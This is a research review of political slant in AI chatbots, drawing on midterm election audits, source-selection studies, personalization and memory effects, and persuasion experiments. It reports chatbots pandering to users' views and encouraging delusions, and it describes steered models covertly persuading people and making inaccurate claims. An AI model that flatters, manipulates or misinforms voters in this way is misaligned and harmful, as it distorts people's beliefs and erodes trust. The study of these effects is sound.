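Before the 2026 US midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions and published the results in *Politico Magazine* on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells labels that warn users about unreliable sources. However, an NPR investigation the following month found a similar problem.

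When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a website whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race, and the ten belonged to a wider group of 37. NPR could not find out who ran them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the ten-site network or its wider group in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

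Few outlets write in detail about one House candidate's position on affordability, so a site created for that purpose will match a question about it unusually well. A network of Republican sites might have worked equally well, so the answer, which favoured a Democrat, does not show that ChatGPT's model favours Democrats. The result also depended on the product. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites.

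### Errors in voting information

Estimates of how often chatbots misinform voters vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products, reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) notes that in the October data, 5.1 percent of all answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote.

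Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting on that study, adds that 5.9 percent of the answers about how to vote could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

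The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 29 percent of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were accurate but left out something useful, and the institute considers 12 percent of all answers potentially misleading. The 12 percent figure is much closer to the other study's result than the 29 percent figure is. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a 90 percent chance of a flawed answer about the midterms, but it counts a partisan lean or a citation to foreign state media as a flaw. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers it tested contained factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

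A wrong deadline is a slant only if such errors hurt one side's voters more than the other's. Innovating for the Public Good also found significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. If English-speaking and Spanish-speaking voters differ in their politics, even an error with no political content could have a political effect.

### Finding where a slant enters

Most audits measure only the combined effect of the question's wording, the available sources, the search system and the model. In the previous section's formula, they measure *R* but not the weights or the constant. Some comparisons do narrow down the cause.

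| Comparison | What it can separate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews and ordinary results for the same search (Xu and colleagues) | The choice of sources for the summary from Google's ordinary ranking | The model and any separate system that selects sources |
| Overviews and the pages they cite (Xu and colleagues) | Errors in writing from errors in the sources | Deliberate omissions and ordinary summarising |
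| Models from three companies answering users' questions (Yang) | Differences between companies | Each company's model and its index |
| ChatGPT without web search (Damião and colleagues) | The model from any live index | The model's training and the wording of the question |
| Copilot and Bing (Damião and colleagues) | Roughly, what the model adds to a search engine's choice of issues | The two products' separate source selection |

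ChatGPT retrieved nothing, so its emphasis on the radical right in Europe must have come from the model or the question. Copilot's resemblance to Bing suggests the search index as the source instead, but that evidence comes from few answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as ordinary search results did, which also points to the index. Yet the chatbots spread false claims less often than the search engines, so the models may have corrected some of what they retrieved. That comparison is a little uneven, because a search page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information.

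The midterm investigations show that partisan pages reached the answers, but they can't establish whether the model or the search system kept the *Kalamazoo Beacon* out, because ChatGPT and Google differ in both. To find out, an outsider would have to give both models the same pages.

Audits also tend to use artificial users. Xu and colleagues started every search with a fresh browser, and Damião and colleagues used bots. Real people have their own wording and, in some products, a history of earlier conversations. Researchers at MIT are studying how answers to voters differ between users, but they told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

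## How agents choose sources and assistants adapt to the user

An agent controls more of the search than the model in a simple retrieval system does. It decides whether to search, writes the queries, picks which results to open and chooses what to report. A preference for one side or one outlet can affect any of these steps, and the user usually sees only the final answer. Products built on a model also add their own instructions, tools and memory of the user, so the same model can give different people different answers.

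### What an agent decides

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the searches. When ChatGPT searched, it ran about three queries per question, received about 43 results and cited about four pages. Most of the words in its first queries had appeared earlier in the conversation, so two people who ask the same question can set off different searches.

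Pages that an agent reads but doesn't cite can still affect the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. An audit that counts citations would miss those pages.

Agents also differ in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 questions, GPT-5.3 ran searches for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When an agent doesn't search, it answers only from what the model learned in training, so the model's slant matters more. When it does search, the company's search tool limits what it can find. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sources of results in ChatGPT and Grok but supplied none in Claude.

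### How small preferences add up

Suppose the web holds 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning pages on a topic, all equally good. At each of four steps, an agent keeps 60 percent of the left-leaning pages and 50 percent of the right-leaning ones. (These figures are invented.)

| Step | Left-leaning pages | Right-leaning pages | Left-leaning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
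| Found by the queries | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Opened | 360 | 250 | 59% |
| Not discarded | 216 | 125 | 63% |
| Reported | 130 | 63 | 67% |

No single step looks very biased, but the answer ends up with two left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one. In general,

final ratio = starting ratio × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ,

where *r* is the share of left-leaning pages that a step keeps, divided by the share of right-leaning pages that it keeps. Here each *r* is 1.2, and 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A step that favoured the right by the same factor would cancel one of the others.

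Real preferences may compound less than this. If an agent that avoids unfamiliar outlets removes most of them in its first step, the later steps have few left to remove. An agent that looks for opposing views before it writes could also undo some of the earlier imbalance.

The direct evidence on whether bias compounds is mixed, and it comes from groups of agents that pass text to one another. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports that bias grew as output moved along a chain of agents built on the same model. For Step-1-flash, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.070 at the first agent to 0.085 at the fourth. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers added a gender bias to some agents' instructions. The added bias hardly affected GPT-5.4 and affected Gemini 3 most, and a judge that arbitrated between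 predictions greatly reduced the effect of one biased agent. Neither experiment involved choosing news, so compounding across an agent's search steps is plausible but unproven.

### Preferences for named outlets

A latent source preference is a model's tendency to favour content because of the outlet named, even when the content is the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers for such preferences. The news outlets used included a set of 20 from the left, centre and right, and a second set with 20 each from the United States, Europe and China.

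Khan and colleagues tested models directly and indirectly. In the direct test, a model chose which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it read two stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet, and chose the story with higher standards. They controlled for the order of the stories and calculated how often each outlet won. If only the content mattered, every outlet would win about half the time.

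Many of the models had clear preferences, and the larger ones usually had stronger preferences than the smaller ones. To compare two models' rankings, Khan and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Twenty outlets make 190 pairs, so if two models ordered 152 pairs the same way and 38 differently, *τ* would be 0.6. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek R1 had markedly different preferences even though both started from the same base model.

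The two tests agreed closely for some models and poorly for others, and the direct test usually showed stronger preferences. A developer who only asks a model which outlets are best may therefore misjudge which ones it will choose.

The preference can also depend on how a source's name appears. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when it was identified by name, but 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on names. A partisan site whose name resembles a respected newspaper's might benefit in the same way.

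### The AllSides experiment

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. A model received an article from each side and had to choose one. The researchers varied the order of the articles and ran six versions of the test. They hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and told the model not to favour any news source in a third. In the other three, they swapped the names between two of the sides, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

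Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. Most models, though not the smallest, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models still often chose right-leaning articles when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Instructing the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for the left and centre.

How often an outlet appears in training data doesn't seem to explain its rank. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The count is crude because it ignores whether the text praised or criticised the outlet.

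### Trust in the outlet or agreement with the article

A model that picks mostly left-leaning news may favour left-leaning arguments, or outlets that it associates with quality and that happen to lean left. Swapping the outlet names on the articles helps to separate these explanations, because a model that favours the arguments would keep choosing the same articles, while one that favours the outlets would choose whichever articles now carry their names. In the AllSides experiment, the choices largely followed the names, though the models also chose right-leaning articles somewhat less often for other reasons. An auditor who counts the outlets a model selects could therefore overestimate how far it agrees with the left.

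Some of this trust is reasonable. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of experts. The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. But among sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers reliable, all three were much more likely to call a right-leaning site unreliable than a centrist or left-leaning one. An agent that prefers sources it considers reliable can therefore also favor centrist and left-leaning ones.

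Under both explanations, the immediate result for the user is less news from the right, but the effects differ over many questions. A model that trusts Reuters will pass on a Reuters story that embarrasses the left, whereas a model that favours left-leaning arguments might not. Trust in an outlet is also useful when the agent can't check a claim itself, but it becomes harmful when the agent gives the outlet's name more weight than better evidence from elsewhere.

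Newer agents sometimes choose a worse option because of its source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the agent selected exactly one. The typical model chose the worse result 68 percent of the time when it came from a source the model preferred and the better result came from a source it avoided. The figure was 2 percent when the sources were swapped and 19 percent when both were neutral.

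Differences between the items explain some of the models' preferences, because hiding the names and web addresses weakened these preferences without removing them. But when Song and colleagues swapped the sources on identical items, every model chose an item more often if it was attributed to a preferred source. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 65 percentage points.

Their results also suggest why a general instruction fails. Some models justified choosing a shop by assuming that it had low prices when the listing gave none. Telling five models that the web address had no relation to the price hardly changed their choices. Replacing the assumption or supplying the missing price worked better. Telling the models that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, and adding the same price to both listings reduced it by 3 to 28. For news, the equivalent might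 be to give the agent a full article instead of a short excerpt, but Song and colleagues did not test news.

### What the product adds to the model

A system prompt can change how often an agent searches. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it used search on 478 of the 1,000 questions instead of 634. It still searched far more often than GPT-5.3 did, so the model mattered more than the instructions.

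Search tools and licensing deals may also change which outlets users see. The Decoder describes a study of German news by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues in which *Welt* and *Bild* made up about 13 percent of the references in ChatGPT's web version, but 2 percent through the programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model directly. Both are conservative outlets owned by Axel Springer, which licenses its content to OpenAI. The comparison shows that a product can favour conservative outlets even if its model leans left, but it doesn't prove that the licensing deal caused the difference.

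Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of major models consistently restricted sensitive content more than their APIs did. An audit through the API could therefore miss a tendency to refuse one side's requests.

Most researchers study chatbots through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the API represents the ChatGPT product. Another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and two research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

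The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 produced about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, but in October, under the same name, it produced far more helpful than harmful behaviour. The study is small (14 conversations for each combination of model and interface) and did not test politics. Still, OpenAI offered these API versions specifically so that researchers could evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

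*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found a smaller gap when seven systems answered the same questions from nine tests through the API and in chat products. Scores were 3.4 points higher through the API on average, but which model scored better could depend on where it was tested. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lost to it in the chat product (90.8 to 93.9). Adding copies of the products' system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap in accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, because companies don't confirm that the API and the chat product use the same version.

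### What memory does to the choice of sources

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later answers. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested the effect of such memories by giving six models the same questions about the 2026 midterms and the same search results, and changing only a short note about the user. If the note indicated that the user preferred a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

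A user who has asked for a particular publisher may welcome that change. Other effects are harder to defend. A note that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media moved the citations to the right. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, although a user who distrusts large news organisations hasn't asked for false information.

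*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) found no consistent effect of a user's political ideology on citations, across three models and questions from the United States and Japan. The two results may be compatible, because this study grouped publishers by type and so could have missed a switch from a left-leaning newspaper to a right-leaning one.

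What an assistant remembers is also unpredictable. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to teach ChatGPT the views of an invented Democrat and an invented Republican. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated the statements ten times. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved the Democrat's support for gun control at the first mention, but had not saved the Republican's support for gun rights after 11 messages. The study used only one account for each persona, so this difference could easily be chance, but it shows that a user's memory file may represent their politics poorly.

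### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) provides the best evidence about real users, though its results are preliminary and the numbers may change. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put election questions to their own accounts. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory.

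Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. The researchers calculated

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting.

Memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the rating scale. It also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This average shift could come from about one answer in 12 moving by a full point while the others stayed the same. The evidence for the shift towards the user's party (*p* < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (*p* < 0.001).

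Raters found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Memory made no substantial difference to the sources or the tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, a form of informational bias.

The design has some weaknesses. Hall and his colleagues found that models' ratings of slant can differ from people's. Also, ChatGPT can often still access a user's name and approximate location when memory is off, so the comparison may miss some of the personalization.

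### Whether personalization pulls users apart

If everyone gets answers from the same model, its slant moves them all in the same direction. Personalization adds a part that differs between users. A simple way to write this is

slant of the answer = *m* + *p* × *u*,

where *m* is the slant that all users receive, *p* is the strength of the personalization, and *u* is +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. With equal numbers of each, the personal part averages to zero, so an audit that reports only the average would miss it. The gap between the two groups is 2*p*. If the shift in the Princeton audit were the same size for both parties, the gap would be about 0.17 points on a scale six points long. Two neighbours who support opposite parties would still get very similar answers on average.

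The gap may be much larger when people reveal their views during a conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with model-written personas who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the persona. The effect was strongest for personas with extreme views, which are probably rarer among real users.

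Adapting to the user can also make an answer more balanced. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested shifted their answers much further for a conservative than for a progressive, because their usual answers already leaned left. In one Princeton example, an Ohio Republican asked about the Senate race, and turning memory on moved the answer's rating from −1.5, which leans Democratic, to a neutral 0. The answer given to a Michigan Democrat became more one-sided, going from 0 to −3 and recommending the Democratic candidate.

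Some differences in the answers users get have nothing to do with political party. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time without a user's history and 35 percent of the time in people's accounts. Such variation exposes users as a group to more options. It divides them politically only if the differences follow their existing views. Even then, a Republican and a Democrat may get more similar information from the same assistant than they would have from the partisan sites they used before.

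## What reading and writing with a slanted model does to beliefs

Most of the alarming figures about AI and political views come from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to change people's minds. The slant a product inherits from its model involves no such instruction, so measuring its influence requires testing an unsteered model, one that answers as it does by default. Far fewer researchers have done this, and the results of two of the most informative experiments conflict.

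### Reading about a little-known event

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues asked 1,912 Americans to read short summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by student groups that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o.

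The GPT-4o summaries came in three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate, so any slant came from framing and emphasis.

Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. They answered on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to make experiments with different scales easier to compare.

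| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of events similar to these two, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

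The evidence for an effect on readers is weaker than the evidence for the lean. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 478 people, and the standard error of the difference is about √(1/478 + 1/478) = 0.065 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 0.01 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The default summaries also had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis by Shu and colleagues moderately supported the conclusion that there was no effect.

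Everyone in the experiment read something, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o moved people to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right. This doesn't matter for someone who would otherwise have opened Wikipedia, because the difference between their effects is the effect of switching to GPT-4o.

The researchers chose obscure events on purpose. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that familiar events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because many people already have firm views about them. He also calls the study's effects modest.

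### Discussing a familiar issue

Aldahoul and colleagues, who placed 43 models on the same scale as voters, also tested whether talking to those models changes people's views. They asked 1,523 Americans to consider four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, then asked the participant to support or oppose the proposal.

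For each topic, the researchers picked the models that leaned furthest in each direction. Some had instructions to argue for their side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic. A separate model presented both sides.

Across all these leaning models, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the side the model favoured. The steered models account for this shift, since the estimate for unsteered models was −0.2 points. Instructing a model to argue moved people 10.6 points further than letting it talk naturally.

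The researchers report the precision of that last estimate as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. For unsteered models it was 0.98, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 1.17. Before collecting the data, they had decided that the smallest effect worth detecting was about 1.56. Percentage points rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the pooled result (an odds ratio of 1.48 for 3.5 points) allows a rough conversion:

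3.5 × ln(1.17) / ln(1.48) ≈ 1.4 points.

The same calculation gives about 4 points for the threshold of 1.56. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an effect of several points, but not against an effect of one point.

The main comparison was between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models, so it would have missed the shift if both kinds had pushed people to the left. That was possible because most models lean left of the public. But neither kind moved people noticeably compared with the balanced model or with no conversation.

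The unsteered models may also have shown little of their slant. The researchers measured each model's lean from one-word answers to survey questions, but most of the models' answers to real political questions look neutral. Half of the unsteered conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favour, compared with 60 percent of steered ones. The null result could therefore mean either that a mild slant does not persuade people or that people seldom encountered one.

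### How the two results fit together

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Shu and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Reading two summaries | Three-minute conversations |
| Topics | Little-known historical events | Well-known policy disputes |
| Comparison | Wikipedia | A balanced conversation or none |
| Outcome | Average on a five-point scale | Support or oppose |
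| Sample | 1,912 people in four groups | 1,523 people giving 6,072 answers |
| Effect of unsteered models | +0.14 standard deviations | Odds ratio of 0.98 |

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. A standard approximation for converting a difference of *d* standard deviations into an odds ratio (OR) is

ln(OR) ≈ 1.81 × *d*.

The history experiment by Shu and colleagues found a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.29. That is slightly above the interval Aldahoul and colleagues report for liberal-leaning unsteered models, which extends to an odds ratio of 1.22 in the liberal direction. But an effect between 0.01 and 0.11 standard deviations lies within both studies' intervals.

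The choice of topics probably matters too. Most Americans have heard many arguments about gun control, but few have an opinion on the Seattle General Strike, so a short summary may supply much of what they know about it. The activity may also matter, because a summary gives every reader the same framing, whereas a user in a conversation can ask about something that brings out no slant. The five-point scale can also register changes of opinion too small to turn opposition into support.

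Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people unsteered summaries, Wikipedia articles or nothing to read, on obscure and familiar topics, and asking everyone the same graded questions. For now, the most reasonable conclusion is that a model's default slant can slightly shift the beliefs of people who know little about a subject, and has little or no effect on beliefs about familiar disputes.

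Other experiments support parts of this account. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The framing changed people's budgets, even though the chatbot was not openly partisan and made no false claims. This shows that emphasis can persuade. But the researchers chose the framing deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often a chatbot's default answers emphasise particular values strongly enough to persuade people.

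### What deliberate persuasion can achieve

Experiments on deliberate persuasion give an upper range for how far a conversation can shift beliefs. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

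A chat with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 points more than a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. That is 41 percent more, which implies that the message shifted them about 7 points. Giving the chatbot information about the user added only 0.43 points.

Effects on support for candidates in a national election were smaller. In a 2025 *Nature* experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The Spokesman-Review reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

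A model can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, some of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and chosen the issues themselves. The advantage seems to come from how much information the models gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

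This suggests why an unsteered model has much less influence. Nearly all of a steered model's claims support one side, while a typical default answer includes some for each side. A default answer with a strong informational bias would fall in between.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject they might never have raised themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began.

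For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against the user's existing view of the policy whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

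The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that the campaign would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is not statistically different from zero.

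One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggested economic topics, and by the end the share had reached 60 percent. If the assistant had no effect on the other 40 percent, the average effect on those who did see a mention was

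0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

This is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so rare exposure cannot be the whole explanation. A passing remark also seems to persuade less than a conversation devoted to the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. Participants' opinions of social media were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable when the assistant had instructions to present it positively than when it gave a balanced view.

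Like the secret campaign, a default slant can affect an answer only when a relevant subject comes up. It is probably weaker on any one policy, since nobody has told the model to look for chances to persuade. But it can appear in answers on many subjects, and it pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas the assistant in the experiment argued against each user's own view. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary use changes opinions on a single policy very little, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of a slant across many policies. A subject that dominates an election would also come up more often than basic income did.

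### How long a shift lasts

Shu et al. and Aldahoul et al. report opinions only from immediately after people read a model's text or talked with it, so the evidence on whether changes in opinion last comes from studies of steered models.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media side experiment (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
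| Models against expert persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Shifts in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If a shift shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, far less than the 14 percent in the last row. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants. Changes in behaviour may not last as long. A model persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but researchers found no remaining effect when they offered the same people another bonus about four and a half months later.

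If the shift in the history experiment faded at the same rate as those in the British one, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after a month. Regular use might renew it before it disappeared. Karell suggests that small effects could accumulate over many uses. In the field experiment, Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week during the campaign and found no clear sign that its effect was growing, but most participants saw too few mentions of basic income for this to be a strong test.

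### What people learn from AI answers

People can still learn accurate facts from a slanted answer. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers tested how much people remembered about the strike and the student protests. Readers of AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia, even when the summaries had a political slant or were labeled as AI-produced. The benefit appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy.

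Because this experiment and the one on opinions used the same participants, the results show that people can become better informed and more slanted at the same time. Someone can correctly remember how many workers went on strike and also leave with a more favourable view of strikes.

The advantage over human writing is less certain. A smaller first experiment, with 193 people, compared a ChatGPT summary with a blog post by experts. The researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers so that its summary would cover them. The blog post contained the same facts, but the experts had not written it with the test in mind, so the answers may have been easier to find in the AI summary. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, make a more modest claim in their title: *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

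Steering can reduce the benefit by making a model's claims less accurate. In the experiments with 76,977 people, fact-checks rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when its instructions told it to persuade with information, and 78 percent with other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. People seem to be poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with human experts, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

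### Writing with a biased assistant

A model's slant can also reach its users' beliefs through writing aids. A person who accepts a suggested sentence has endorsed it, even if they would not have written it themselves.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions that independent judges saw in the posts and the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

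*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and the shift was larger than when people read a list of arguments, so exposure to the arguments does not fully explain it.

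*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. People who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more effort judging and developing the AI's suggestions. Developing an argument may make it more convincing to the writer than only reading it would. A suggestion may also keep the writer from remembering an argument for the other side.

In the autocomplete experiments, warning participants about the bias did not prevent their views from shifting. Warnings seem to work better in conversations with chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning beforehand gave some protection. This may be because people can easily recognise and resist a chatbot's argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion looks like help with their own sentence.

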